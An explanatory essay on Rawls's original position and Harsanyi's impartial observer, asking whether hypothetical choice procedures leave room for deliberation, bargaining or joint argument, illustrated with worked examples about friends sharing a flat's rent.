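# Whether the original position and similar hypothetical choice procedures leave room for deliberation

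## The original position and four kinds of reasoning

The original position is a thought experiment in political philosophy in which people choose the basic principles of justice for their society without knowing their own place in it, such as whether they will be rich or poor, gifted or ordinary, religious or not. The American philosopher John Rawls put it at the centre of his account of justice. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) argued that the right principles are those that free and equal people would agree to in a situation fair to all of them, and he designed the original position to be that situation. The agreement is hypothetical, and Rawls did not think anyone had to actually make it.

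The original position has older precedents. Thomas Hobbes and John Locke justified government by asking what people would accept if they had none, and David Hume and Adam Smith tied moral judgement to the view of an impartial spectator. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the original position differs from the spectator mainly in representing a general agreement among the members of a society rather than the judgement of one person. Critics have doubted that it represents an agreement, because if the choosers all know and want the same things, it is hard to see what they could have to say to one another.

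### How the choice works

Rawls calls the imagined choosers the parties. The philosopher stipulates what they know and want, then works out which principles they would choose for a society's main institutions, such as its constitution, its economic system and the family. Each party tries to advance his or her own aims as far as possible, without concern for the other parties or envy of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Rawls later compared the parties to trustees. A trustee who gave up her client's interests out of kindness to someone else's client would be failing at her job. This does not make the parties selfish, since the aims they protect may include a faith, a family or the relief of other people's poverty.

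A veil of ignorance hides each party's class, race, sex, talents and intelligence. It also hides their conception of the good, meaning the aims and convictions that make life worth living for them, and facts of temperament such as a dislike of risk. The parties do not know how rich their society is or which generation they belong to. They know general facts about economics, psychology and social organisation, and they know that goods are moderately scarce and that people's aims conflict.

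Rawls uses taxes to explain why the parties must not know their own circumstances. A man who knew he was rich might propose that taxes for welfare count as unjust, while one who knew he was poor would most likely propose the opposite. Locke's social contract has the same weakness on a larger scale, because his contractors know everything about themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they begin with equal political rights but end up accepting a constitution under which only a small class of propertied men can vote.

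Because the parties do not know their own aims, Rawls has them judge principles by the primary goods they would secure: rights and liberties, opportunities and the powers that go with offices, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect (the features of institutions that let people feel secure in their own worth). These goods help with almost any plan of life, so the parties prefer more of them to less, and anyone who turns out not to want the income can decline it.

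The parties choose from a short list they are given, mostly of doctrines familiar from the history of philosophy. It contains Rawls's two principles; the classical principle of utility, which favours the greatest total satisfaction; the average principle, which favours the greatest satisfaction per person; perfectionism, which directs society towards human excellence; mixtures, such as average utility above a fixed social minimum; and views that balance several principles case by case. To get on the list, a conception must meet five formal conditions, which exclude the various forms of egoism. Its principles must not single out individuals by name, they must apply to everyone, everyone must know of them, they must rank conflicting claims, and no further standard may overrule them.

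The parties then compare the conceptions two at a time and choose one once they all agree that it is better than each of the others. Rawls concedes that limiting them to a list is unsatisfactory. He would have preferred them to choose among all possible conceptions of justice, but he saw no way to describe the parties that would ensure they thought of the best one. He therefore claims only that they would choose his principles from this list, and a different list would generally need a different argument.

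The agreement must be unanimous and permanent, so no one can reopen it when the veil lifts. If the parties cannot agree, they fall back on general egoism, under which everyone is free to pursue his own interests. They must also avoid promising what they could not keep, or could keep only with great difficulty, once they knew their real positions. Rawls calls this difficulty the strains of commitment. He argues that the parties would choose two principles. The first secures equal basic liberties. The second requires fair equality of opportunity and permits social and economic inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. The latter condition is known as the difference principle. Part of his case rests on an analogy between the two principles and maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best.

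### Thick and thin veils

Other philosophers and economists have used a much thinner veil, which changes what the choosers can reason about. Suppose that three friends, Ana, Ben and Chloe, are about to rent a flat with three unequal rooms. A chooser behind a thin veil knows everything about them except which one she is. She knows that Ana badly wants the largest room, that Ben is rarely at home, and that Chloe has spent years in the worst room of every flat and hardly minds any more. A chooser behind a thick veil knows none of this. She knows that tenants in general need sleep, privacy and some money left at the end of the month, and she has to use that knowledge to choose a rule for dividing the rent.

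Behind the thin veil, the chooser knows everybody's desires, and it seems natural to look for the arrangement that satisfies them best overall. The economist John Harsanyi did this and concluded that an impartial chooser would maximise expected utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls rejected this approach because institutions shape what people want, so a choice that takes existing desires as given carries the faults of existing institutions into the principles meant to judge them. Its example is a segregated society whose laws give weight to racially prejudiced preferences. In the milder case of the flat, a chooser behind the thin veil sees that Chloe hardly minds the worst room and gives it to her, though she may hardly mind only because nobody ever offered her a better one.

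Utilitarians object that the thick veil makes it impossible to settle what is just, since that requires knowing what people want. Alasdair MacIntyre and Michael Sandel argue instead that a person who has forgotten her deepest commitments is in no condition to choose ethical principles. Rawls answers that one can judge the background conditions for pursuing one's aims without knowing the aims, much as anyone can see the use of personal security. That seems right as far as it goes, but parties who don't know their aims never discuss whether an aim is worth having, which is a good part of what people argue about in politics. A thin veil does not restore that discussion, since it reveals the aims only as data.

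### Calculation, deliberation, bargaining, joint argument

The friends' case also illustrates the different activities called reasoning. Say the rent is 1,800 euros a month and the rooms measure 20, 15 and 10 square metres. If the friends have agreed to pay by floor area, the rest is calculation. Dividing 1,800 by 45 gives 40 euros per square metre, so Ana pays 800 for the large room, Ben 600 and Chloe 400. Calculation in this sense derives a choice from aims, information and a decision rule that are all fixed, so the result doesn't depend on who does it.

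Now suppose that Ana, alone, asks herself why she wants the large room. She remembers that she wanted it for a piano, which she sold last year. She realizes that she would miss quiet in this flat, and she comes to prefer the small room at the back. This is individual deliberation because weighing reasons has changed what she wants. Calculating from her old preferences would not have changed them.

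Ben bargains instead. The landlord will let the flat only if Ben signs the lease, and he tells the others that he will pull out unless his share drops from 600 to 300. They have nowhere else to go, so they split the missing 300 between them, though no one has come to think that 300 is a fair price for Ben's room. In bargaining, people with settled aims trade offers and threats, and the terms depend on who would lose least by walking away.

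In joint argument, the friends give one another reasons and may change their minds. Chloe says floor area is the wrong measure, because the only way to the balcony runs through her room. Ana had not thought of that and gives up the rule. Ben answers that the balcony also makes Chloe's room the brightest in the flat, and Chloe partly agrees. They end up with a standard none of them had in mind at the start.

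Real conversations mix all four kinds of reasoning, and the border between calculation and deliberation is easy to miss. Applying the floor-area rule is calculation, but deciding that floor area is what ought to count takes deliberation. Rawls's use of the word "deliberation" doesn't help to separate the two, because he applies it to whatever the parties do, including reasoning he hopes to make strictly deductive.

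### What Rawls rules out, and what remains in dispute

Bargaining, at least in its usual form, is the one activity that Rawls plainly means to exclude. His reasons appear in his discussion of the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, who in 1955 used game theory to divide playing time fairly between two musicians, Matthew and Luke. Matthew plays the trumpet and would rather have both of them play at once than neither. Luke plays the piano and would rather have neither play than both. Matthew therefore has the stronger threat, and the analysis gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls then supposes that Matthew is a drummer who does not care whether Luke plays, in which case the same method lets Matthew drum whenever he likes. Rawls thinks a procedure with that result measures power rather than fairness.

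The veil of ignorance hides the information that the parties would need to bargain. A party who threatened to hold out for better terms would not know which terms were better for him, and a coalition would not know how to favour its own members. Rawls finds one exception, which is that the parties know they are all alive at the same time, so they could agree to save nothing for later generations. To prevent this, he stipulates that the parties care about their descendants, or that they must choose a savings principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

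Rawls's text is less settled about the other three activities. The parties certainly calculate to some extent. In his 1971 book, he calls the theory of justice a part of the theory of rational choice and writes that one should aim at "a kind of moral geometry". But he also admits that his reasoning falls far short of geometry, and he says that the parties' decision depends on a balance of considerations for and against each conception. That kind of weighing looks more like individual deliberation, unless the description of the original position has already fixed all the weights.

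Véronique Munoz-Dardé, a philosopher writing in Revista IDEES, calls this an equivocation and points out that Rawls later withdrew the remark about rational choice as "simply a mistake". On his corrected view, the account of the parties uses rational choice theory as a tool within a conception of justice that is grounded in something else. She contrasts this with Lara Buchak's reading, in which the choosers behind the veil face gambles over social positions. The correction is good evidence of what Rawls came to intend, but it does not settle what the parties are doing, since they may still have only rational choice to reason with.

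Of the four kinds of reasoning, joint argument has the most doubtful place in the original position. Rawls gives every party the right to make proposals and submit reasons for them, which sounds like the rules of an assembly. He imagines a referee who carries the proposals and reasons between the parties, but then dismisses the referee as superfluous because people in identical positions will find the same arguments convincing. This remark has led critics to say that the parties are really one person.

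### Three points of view

Much of the dispute comes from confusing three groups of people that the theory distinguishes. The first is the parties in the original position. The second is the citizens of a well-ordered society, which Rawls defines as one where everyone accepts the same principles of justice and knows that the others do, and where the main institutions generally satisfy those principles and people know it. The third is you and me, who read the theory and have to decide whether to believe it.

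Citizens differ from the parties in nearly every relevant respect. They know their own wealth, faith and talents. They also have a sense of justice, so they keep to the principles even where they could get away with exploiting an advantage. Rawls warns against taking the parties' lack of interest in one another as a description of human beings, or of how people in a just society would feel. Citizens also still have things to argue about, because the two principles contain no formula for resolving conflicts between basic liberties, such as between free speech and personal security in a hate speech case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reasonable people can be expected to go on disagreeing about such cases and to need democratic or judicial procedures to settle them.

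Unlike the parties, you and I know who we are, and we live in societies that are far from well-ordered. The parties assume that everyone will comply with whatever they choose. Charles Mills objected that principles for such an ideal society cannot be used to measure the injustice of a racist one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Topics on the Original Position* replies that people need a universal standard before they can say how far their society departs from it. Mills and his opponents are debating how to use the original position, which only people outside it could do.

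Rawls says that any of us can also enter the original position at any time by reasoning within its restrictions, though he expects our own inclinations to influence our reasoning. Most of our work, however, is designing the position. The parties cannot decide what they are allowed to know, so we have to decide, for example, that they may know economics but not their own religion.

Rawls calls the method for this work reflective equilibrium. We begin with conditions on the choice that most people would find reasonable and see what principles follow. Then we compare those principles with our considered judgements, the ones we hold with most confidence and least self-interest. His examples are that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are wrong. He thinks we are much less sure about the right distribution of wealth. Where principles and judgements clash, we can change the description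 of the original position or give up the judgement, since no judgement is beyond revision. Reflective equilibrium is the state in which our principles and judgements fit together after we have revised each in light of the other. It may not last, because a new case or a new doubt about the conditions can upset it.

Whether the original position leaves room for deliberation therefore depends on which kind of reasoning is at issue, who is doing it, and from which of the three points of view. A critic who proves that the parties merely calculate has not yet shown anything about how you and I reason, since we chose what the parties may know and can reject the result if we find it unbelievable. Pointing to lively debate among citizens, however, does not answer a critic who thinks the principles themselves should have come out of an argument between people who disagree.

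## Whether many parties reduce to one chooser

In section 24 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls dismisses the referee as superfluous and adds that we can view the parties' agreement "from the standpoint of one person selected at random". If anyone prefers one conception of justice to another after due reflection, everyone does, and they agree unanimously. Several critics replied that if one person can do all the choosing, Rawls does not have a contract.

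The argument has six steps:

1. The parties have the same information, because the veil of ignorance hides everything that sets them apart.
2. They have the same aims, since each prefers more primary goods to fewer.
3. They reason in the same way.
4. Each of them therefore ranks the conceptions of justice on the list in the same order.
5. One party, picked at random, can therefore stand for all of them.
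6. The agreement between them therefore adds nothing.

Rawls accepts everything up to the fifth step. He insists that the parties have the same information because he wants the original position to be a viewpoint that anyone can take up at any time and reach the same result. For this reason, he denies that it is an assembly of everyone who will ever live. He writes that saying the parties would choose a conception is equivalent to saying that reasoning under certain restrictions would lead to it.

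The parties need not have all the same aims. One may turn out to be a monk and another a gambler, with hardly an aim in common. But neither can act on an aim she doesn't know she has, so both rely on the aims they know they share: securing the primary goods and advancing what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "higher-order interests", such as the interest in being able to form and revise a plan of life.

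The claim that the parties reason alike is more doubtful, since two careful people can weigh the same evidence differently. If the parties always weighed it the same way, they would all rank the conceptions of justice alike, and any one of them could stand for the rest. That alone would not show that their agreement adds nothing.

Suppose three friends, Ana, Ben and Chloe, are alike in everything that bears on renting a flat together, and the landlord wants a joint lease, which makes each of them liable for the whole rent. A letting agent who asks Ana whether she would sign also learns what Ben and Chloe would do. But Ana's signature does not commit the others, and she would not want to sign without them, so the lease still needs all three. A merely hypothetical lease may bind nobody, but someone deciding whether she would sign it still has to think about what signing would commit her to.

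### Three conclusions about the contract

In *Contracts and Choices*, Jean Hampton (1980) argued that no contractual agreement on Rawls's two principles takes place in the original position, and that none ought to. Rawls had defended the word "contract" because it suggests several people with conflicting claims, and principles that all of them can accept. But the veil stops the parties from seeing where their own claims conflict. The purpose of the veil also gives some support to Hampton's bolder claim, that no contract ought to take place. The terms of a contract usually reflect what each person has to offer and to lose, and Rawls did not want the principles of justice to reflect that.

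David Gauthier also held that the parties' agreement is one person's rational choice, but he was more interested in what several choosers could do. In *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality* (1979), he started from Rawls's claim that the theory of justice is part of the theory of rational choice. In *Bargaining and Justice* (1985), he asked what we could learn about principles of justice from the theory of rational bargaining. The best-known solution in that theory is John Nash's, which selects the outcome that maximises the product of people's gains over what they would have without an agreement. Gauthier rejected Nash's assumption that removing options nobody would have chosen leaves the result unchanged. Nash's solution is still a convenient way to see what happens when the bargainers are identical.

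Suppose Ana and Ben must agree on one of three rules for dividing the rent. The table shows how well each rule satisfies each of them, on scales where both score 2 if they fail to agree and lose the flat.

| Rule | Ana | Ben | Product of gains | Product if Ben were just like Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 7 × 1 = 7 | 7 × 7 = 49 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 2 × 6 = 12 | 2 × 2 = 4 |

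Ana likes A best and Ben likes C best, but Nash's solution is B, which neither would have picked alone. If Ben were just like Ana, the solution would be A, the rule Ana would have picked without him. In general, when two people have the same utility *u* for each option and the same fallback *d*, the product of their gains is (*u* − *d*)². Among the options that beat the fallback, this product is largest where *u* is largest, so the solution is what either of them would have chosen alone. The same is true of any bargaining rule that never selects an option that everyone likes less than another.

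The veil therefore prevents unfair bargaining and also leaves bargaining theory with nothing to explain. This is a serious loss for Gauthier, who hoped to learn about justice from that theory, but not for Rawls, who objected to Braithwaite's division of the musicians' evenings because the results of bargaining reflect the parties' power.

In *Contract Theory and Justification*, a chapter of a book he first published in 1982, Sandel (2012) argues that the parties discover principles rather than choose them. He asks why the original position is an appropriate way to think about justice at all, even if the parties would choose Rawls's principles. His argument relies on two meanings of "agree". Ana and Ben can agree to split a bill, which takes two people and an act of will. They can also agree that 1,800 divided by 45 is 40, which only requires seeing that it's true, and Ana could do that alone.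 Sandel thinks the parties can agree only in the second sense, so what looked like a contract is an "intersubjective being" becoming aware of itself.

A review of Sandel in Partisan Review (1984) helps explain why he introduces a subject wider than any individual. Rawls had written that the difference principle amounts to an agreement to regard the distribution of natural talents as a common asset. But it is individual people who have these talents, so Sandel asks what entitles the parties to treat the talents as common property. The question would have an answer if the talents really belonged to the wider subject, but Rawls could hardly welcome that answer.

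Rawls claims less than this in his revised edition. He speaks of treating the distribution of abilities "in some respects as a collective asset", and explains that the more fortunate may benefit only in ways that help those who have lost out. Separate people can accept such a rule, just as homeowners can pool the risk of fire and still own separate houses. This reply works better if there are several parties, because each can then give up part of her own claim to what her talents might earn, whereas a single chooser would be deciding about everyone's claims.

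The fact that everyone would make the same choice doesn't show that nobody chooses. A chess player who sees mate in one still chooses the move, although any competent player would choose it. It is we who discover something when we work out what the parties would choose, and Sandel's argument gains some plausibility from confusing our point of view with theirs.

A single chooser can also be a genuine chooser on the account in Gaus and Thrasher's *Rational choice and the original position* (2015). They hold that a principle of justice is justified because the "chooser(s)" would rationally choose it under specified conditions. The choice is not evidence that the principle was already correct, as a discovery would be. Nor does the justification come from consent, which they think is never strictly a concern for any theorist of the original position. They read both Rawls and Harsanyi as trying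 to reach an impartial standpoint through a "parametric" choice, in which one individual takes the circumstances as fixed and does not have to anticipate anyone else's choices.

On this view, the number of choosers does not matter much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* gives a general model with a similar implication, in which an imagined chooser's decision gives real people a reason to comply as far as they share, or could share, the reasons behind it. The number of imagined choosers does not determine how many real people share their reasons.

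### The impartial spectator

In Rawls's reconstruction, the impartial spectator of Hume and Smith has all the relevant information and no stake of his own. He imagines himself in each person's place in turn and, through sympathy, feels that person's pleasure or pain. Pains cancel pleasures, and his approval is as strong as the balance that remains. He therefore approves most strongly of the institutions that produce the greatest total satisfaction, as the classical principle of utility requires.

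Rawls objects that the spectator treats many people's satisfactions as each of us treats our own. He quotes the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, who asks why, if it is rational for me to choose a painful visit to the dentist to avoid a toothache, it is not rational to choose a similar pain for Jones when nothing else will spare Robinson a pain as bad as my toothache. Rawls would answer that Jones and Robinson are different people. Escaping the toothache compensates me for the visit to the dentist, but nothing compensates Jones. Rawls concludes that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons" and mistakes impersonality for impartiality.

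Rawls objects to merging the lives that an observer judges, not to having a single judge. He allows that an ideal observer might approve of exactly those institutions that satisfy the principles chosen in the original position, provided that we do not also describe the observer as summing up everyone's pleasures. His own single chooser, a party picked at random, does not merge the lives, because she expects to live only one of them, and if it goes badly, she will not feel anybody else's gain.

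Rawls borrows a case from Thomas Nagel that separates the two issues. Imagine someone who knows she is about to split into all the members of a society, each with separate experiences and memories. She chooses the society's principles alone, and she isn't gambling, because she will become every member. Rawls admits that it is unclear what she would choose, but he thinks the classical principle of utility no longer seems the natural choice and his two principles are more plausible. If he is right, one person can respect the separateness of persons as long as she knows she is choosing for separate lives.

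A single chooser must still have a conflict to settle. Rawls imagines a group of perfect altruists who all vote to do whatever everyone else wants. They decide nothing, because nobody has expressed a wish that the others could help fulfil. A problem of justice therefore needs at least two people who want something of their own, but these people need not be the choosers. A single party who knows that the members of her society will make conflicting claims has as much of a problem to solve as many parties would.

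So far, one chooser seems to be enough, but she might still choose utilitarianism. Someone who will live only one life can gamble on which life it will be, and Rawls describes average utilitarianism as the ethic of a single rational individual, not averse to risk, who tries to maximise his own prospects. If the parties are to reject that gamble, they must differ from such an individual in some way, and Rawls looks for part of the difference in the idea of an agreement.

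### A pledge without a bargain

In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the original position, Samuel Freeman defends the contract against Hampton and Gauthier. He thinks their objection rests on a commercial idea of contract. A common-law contract requires consideration, something given in exchange for something received, and the parties cannot trade when they don't know what they have. Freeman replies that some contracts are mutual pledges to live by shared principles. People make such pledges when they marry or found a religious association, and the signers of the Mayflower Compact pledged to form "a civil body politic" under just and equal laws. He adds the United States Constitution as an example in a later version of the entry.

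According to Freeman, the parties exchange commitments, each agreeing to uphold the principles on condition that the others do too. Once institutions embody the principles, the parties have no legal way out. They must also agree in good faith, by which Freeman means that they expect to endorse the principles willingly as members of society, not just put up with them.

Freeman's examples are not quite parallel to the original position. A bride can say no when the groom says yes, and any of the Mayflower's settlers could have refused to sign. The parties in the original position all rank the conceptions of justice alike, so none of them can refuse while the others accept. Each makes her pledge conditional on the others' pledges, but she already knows they will give them. Freeman also grants that the parties do not design a conception of justice together through wide-ranging discussion. He has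 shown that there can be a contract without bargaining, but the parties still have no need to argue with one another.

The pledge does, however, require each party to ask whether she could keep it in the worst position that a principle might assign her. If she were merely choosing, she would only need to ask which principle offers her the best prospects. This is how the strains of commitment enter Rawls's argument. He says that people can agree to fewer things than they can rationally choose, because a person can rationally take a chance while fully intending to back out if she loses.

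### The gambler and the servant

Suppose that a society must choose between two principles. Under the first, one person in twenty is a bonded servant for life so that the others can live very well. Under the second, nobody is a servant and everyone lives fairly well. In the first society, servants have a utility of 1 and the others have 10. In the second, everyone has 9. A lone gambler compares the expected utilities by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding up the results. With one chance in twenty of being a servant, the first society gives him 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1 = 9.55. He prefers this to a certain 9, and he plans to run away if he turns out to be a servant.

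A party who makes an agreement cannot plan to run away if she ends up a servant. She must have reason to believe that she would then willingly uphold the principle that made her one, and nothing she knows about human psychology gives her such a reason. She therefore cannot agree to the first principle in good faith, however good the odds.

Rawls thinks that the principle of utility creates a milder strain of the same kind. It may require people who are already badly off to accept still lower prospects over their whole lives so that others can have more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics answer that education could teach people to accept this for the general welfare, much as they have long accepted limits on their liberties for their religion. The critics may be right about some sacrifices, though it is hard to believe that they are right about the servant's.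 Either way, the disagreement is about what people can bring themselves to do, and one well-informed chooser could investigate that as well as an assembly could.

A prudent lone chooser could take most of this into account. She can foresee that servants would resent their position and that runaways would be caught. If this lowers a servant's utility from 1 to −3, the expected utility of the first society falls to 9.35, which is still more than 9. She would prefer the second society only if the servants' utility fell below −10. If the strain is only a loss of utility, enough benefits to other people can outweigh it.

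Freeman's requirement of good faith instead removes the first principle from consideration before anyone compares utilities. A lone chooser can follow this requirement too, if we tell her to consider only principles she could willingly uphold in every position. Gaus and Thrasher say that the conditions of the choice, and not only its rationality, help to justify the result. On their view, good faith could be one of those conditions, and a single chooser would reach the same result as Freeman's parties.

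Rawls does not treat the strains of commitment as an absolute bar. He concedes that any principle may demand a large sacrifice from somebody. People who have done well out of unjust institutions may face one, for example, though he thinks they will know that they could not have kept their position anyway. He says that if every available conception carried similar risks, we would have to set the problem aside. The strains count against utility because his two principles are easier to live with, and the lone chooser can make that comparison too.

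If she is choosing only for herself, she has no reason to treat the requirement as more than prudence. Someone who resolves to accept whatever comes and then breaks the resolution lets down nobody else, and she could have released herself from it at any time. But only the people to whom she made a promise can release her from it, and they may have committed their own lives to the same principle because she did. If she knew all along that she would not keep her promise as a servant, she deceived them.

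The other people who matter here are the members of the society. Freeman says that Rawls has in effect two social contracts, and that the agreement among the parties follows the pattern of one among the citizens of a well-ordered society. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon inferred that the fundamental point of view in Rawls's theory is that of a person in society, and that the original position is unnecessary. One can accept the first claim without the second, since imagining a single chooser may still be a useful way to test what citizens could accept. Imagining several parties is no more useful, because if they all have the same information, aims and way of reasoning, the others add nothing to the chooser's argument. The other citizens do add something, because they give the chooser a reason not to gamble with lives that she may not have to live.

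## Harsanyi's argument that impartial choice maximises expected utility

Rawls wanted to keep a single chooser from gambling with other people's lives. John Harsanyi argued that a chooser who was free to gamble, and had the same chance of being anyone, would choose as a utilitarian does. He meant this argument to fill a gap in utilitarianism. Jeremy Bentham told his readers to add up the good and bad effects of an act on each person, but as Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, he never explained why they should add. By the 1950s, many economists had stopped adding up utilities. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, reports that the idea of welfare as a sum of measurable utilities had not survived criticism from Vilfredo Pareto's school. The economist Abram Bergson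 had proposed instead that each person use whatever formula for welfare suited their own values.

### An equal chance of being anyone

William Vickrey, another economist, had already sketched a similar argument in 1945. He later compared the chooser to an immigrant who must decide which country to move to without knowing what income she will have there. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, explains that her income is the only thing Vickrey's immigrant doesn't know about herself. She judges every income by her own tastes and attitude to risk, so two immigrants will agree only if they have the same attitude to risk, which Vickrey assumed they do.

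Harsanyi published his version in 1953, in a few lines according to Mongin and Pivato's *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty* (2018). His chooser, whom he came to call an impartial observer, judges a society without knowing what her position in it would be. Harsanyi says this condition is met if she has an equal chance of getting any position, from the best to the worst. Two years later, he added in a footnote that she must also have an equal chance of having each person's attitudes and tastes. Harsanyi's veil is therefore thin, because she still knows what each person is like. If she imagines being Chloe in the worst room of the flat, she considers how much Chloe would mind it, which is hardly at all.

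As Mongin reads Harsanyi, the observer needs only to understand other people, whereas the impartial spectator of Hume and Smith feels their pleasures and pains through sympathy. The observer knows the laws of psychology and deduces from them what she would want if the causes that formed Chloe's tastes had formed her own.

### The axioms of expected utility

Someone who may turn out to be anyone is choosing among lotteries over lives, so Harsanyi needed a theory of how to choose among lotteries. He took it from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who had proved that a person whose preferences meet a few conditions, known as axioms, chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give four axioms about prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

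1. Completeness: of any two prospects, she finds the first at least as good as the second, or the second at least as good as the first.
2. Transitivity: if she finds one prospect at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, she finds the first at least as good as the third.
3. Independence: if she prefers one prospect to another, she still prefers it after we mix the same chance of some third prospect into both.
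4. Continuity: if she prefers a first prospect to a second and the second to a third, then some gamble between the first and the third is better than the second, and some other gamble between them is worse.

She must also evaluate a gamble whose prizes are further gambles by the overall probabilities of the final outcomes. Harsanyi (1978) argued in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* that no one who makes policy can escape requirements of this kind.

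The axioms let us measure how much someone wants a thing by the risks she would take to get it. Suppose Ana is looking at four flats. She likes the one with a garden best and the one above a nightclub least, so we give them utilities of 1 and 0. She is indifferent between a flat on the top floor and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the garden flat and a 30 per cent chance of the nightclub flat, so the top-floor flat has a utility of 0.7. By the same method, a flat by the station has a utility of 0.4.

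Now we offer her a coin toss between the top-floor flat and the station flat. She can replace each flat with the gamble that she finds equally good. The coin toss then gives her a 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55 chance of the garden flat. Since we measure utility by that chance, the coin toss has a utility of 0.55, which is also its expected utility. The rule of multiplying and adding comes from the laws of probability, once we allow her to swap things she finds equally good.

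The end points 0 and 1 were arbitrary. We could multiply all of Ana's utilities by 60 and add 20 without changing any of her choices, just as converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change how hot it is.

### From separate lives to an average

Harsanyi's argument then goes as follows, for a society of *n* people and a possible state of that society, *x*:

1. To judge *x* impartially, the observer considers a lottery that gives her a probability of 1/*n* of living in *x* as the first person, with that person's tastes, a probability of 1/*n* of living in it as the second, and so on.
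2. Her preferences satisfy the axioms. She therefore has a utility *u*ᵢ(*x*) for living in *x* as person *i*, and she values the lottery at its expected utility.
3. When she compares two lives of the same person, or two gambles over that person's lives, she accepts that person's own preferences. Her utilities for Ana's possible lives are therefore Ana's own utilities, after she has stretched or shifted Ana's scale to fit it onto hers.
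4. One state of society is morally better than another if she would prefer it on these terms.

It follows that she ranks states of society by the formula

*W*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ *u*ᵢ(*x*),

which tells her to add up everyone's utilities and divide by the number of people. This is average utilitarianism.

In the third step, the observer has to compare Ana's life with Chloe's to put their utilities on a single scale. Ana's utilities run from 0 for the nightclub flat to 1 for the garden flat. On the observer's scale, being Ana above the nightclub might be worth 20, and being Ana with a garden 80. The top-floor flat, which has a utility of 0.7 for Ana, is then worth 20 + 0.7 × 60 = 62. Chloe hardly minds where she lives, so the observer might put her worst and best flats at 45 and 55. A flat that scores 0.7 on Chloe's own scale is then worth only 52. Both 0.7s come from Ana's and Chloe's preferences,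 but the observer has to find the 20, 80, 45 and 55 by comparing their lives.

Suppose she has done this for a whole society, which consists of three groups of equal size. She can choose among three sets of institutions:

| Institutions | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 100 | 50 |
| B | 30 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| C | 25 | 45 | 65 | 45 |

The average for A is (10 + 40 + 100)/3 = 50, so she chooses A. Under A, people in group 1 have 20 less than under B, but people in group 3 have 50 more, and she is equally likely to belong to either group. If the population size is fixed, maximising the average and maximising the total lead to the same choice. Harsanyi (1975) thought that maximin, which would select B, leads to absurd decisions.

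The table lists utilities rather than incomes, so if an extra thousand euros means little to people who are already rich, the figures already reflect this. The fact that people in group 3 already have so much is therefore not a good reason to count their last few units for less.

Once we have the nine utilities and the equal chances, the choice is a calculation, and if two observers disagreed about it, one of them would have made an arithmetic mistake. But someone must first decide what the utilities measure, how one person's compare with another's, and why the observer should have an equal chance of being each person.

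### The theorem without a veil

Harsanyi's 1955 paper also contains a different proof, now called the aggregation theorem, that doesn't require anyone to imagine being someone else. Each person's ranking of prospects and a moral ranking of the same prospects must all satisfy the axioms of expected utility. The only link between the personal rankings and the moral one is the Pareto condition. Under this condition, if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally, and if it is also better for someone, it is morally better.

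Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the main idea with two gambles. Suppose Ana wants a piano and Ben wants a bicycle. In the first gamble, a coin toss decides whether both get what they want or neither does. In the second, heads gives Ana her piano and tails gives Ben his bicycle. In both gambles, Ana has a 50 per cent chance of the piano and Ben has a 50 per cent chance of the bicycle. If that is all they care about, the gambles are equally good for each of them, so the Pareto condition makes them equally good morally.

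Let the moral utility of neither getting anything be 0. The expected moral utility of the first gamble is then half the moral utility of both presents together. The expected moral utility of the second is half the moral utility of Ana's piano plus half that of Ben's bicycle. Since the gambles are equally good, the moral utility of both presents together is the sum of their separate moral utilities.

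This proof supports only a weighted sum, because it does not determine how much Ana's piano counts against Ben's bicycle. To get equal weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, which implies that an outcome becomes neither better nor worse if Ana and Ben merely swap levels of well-being. We can apply this principle only if we can already compare Ana's level of well-being with Ben's.

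Egalitarians have a reason to reject the Pareto condition itself. The first gamble always leaves Ana and Ben equally well off, whereas the second always leaves one worse off than the other. Greaves mentions a related objection, that people who value equality in itself have principled grounds for rejecting Pareto conditions that apply to prospects. Peter Diamond raised a similar objection to independence in 1967. Suppose Ana and Ben both want the only piano, and it would be equally good for either of them to have it. If the moral ranking satisfies the axioms, tossing a coin for the piano is no better than handing it to Ana, although most people would say the coin toss is fairer.

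The aggregation theorem involves no imagined chooser, so the objection that the parties are really one person doesn't apply to it. The person who draws up the moral ranking may know who she is. A critic of the veil who wants to avoid utilitarian conclusions therefore still has to find fault with the axioms or the Pareto condition.

### Whether the utilities measure welfare

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark object to how Harsanyi interprets both theorems. Sen grants that if the axioms hold, social welfare is a weighted sum of the utilities that von Neumann and Morgenstern defined. But we found Ana's utilities by asking which gambles she would accept, so they may reflect how she feels about risk without measuring how well off she is.

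Suppose the numbers in the table measured well-being instead of utility, and that people are cautious about gambling with their well-being, so that the utility of each level of well-being is, say, its square root. The average utility is now about 6.50 for A, 6.29 for B and 6.59 for C. The observer picks C, although A contains the most well-being. She still satisfies every axiom and maximises average utility, but she is no longer a utilitarian. She is a prioritarian, who thinks a gain in well-being matters more when it goes to someone worse off.

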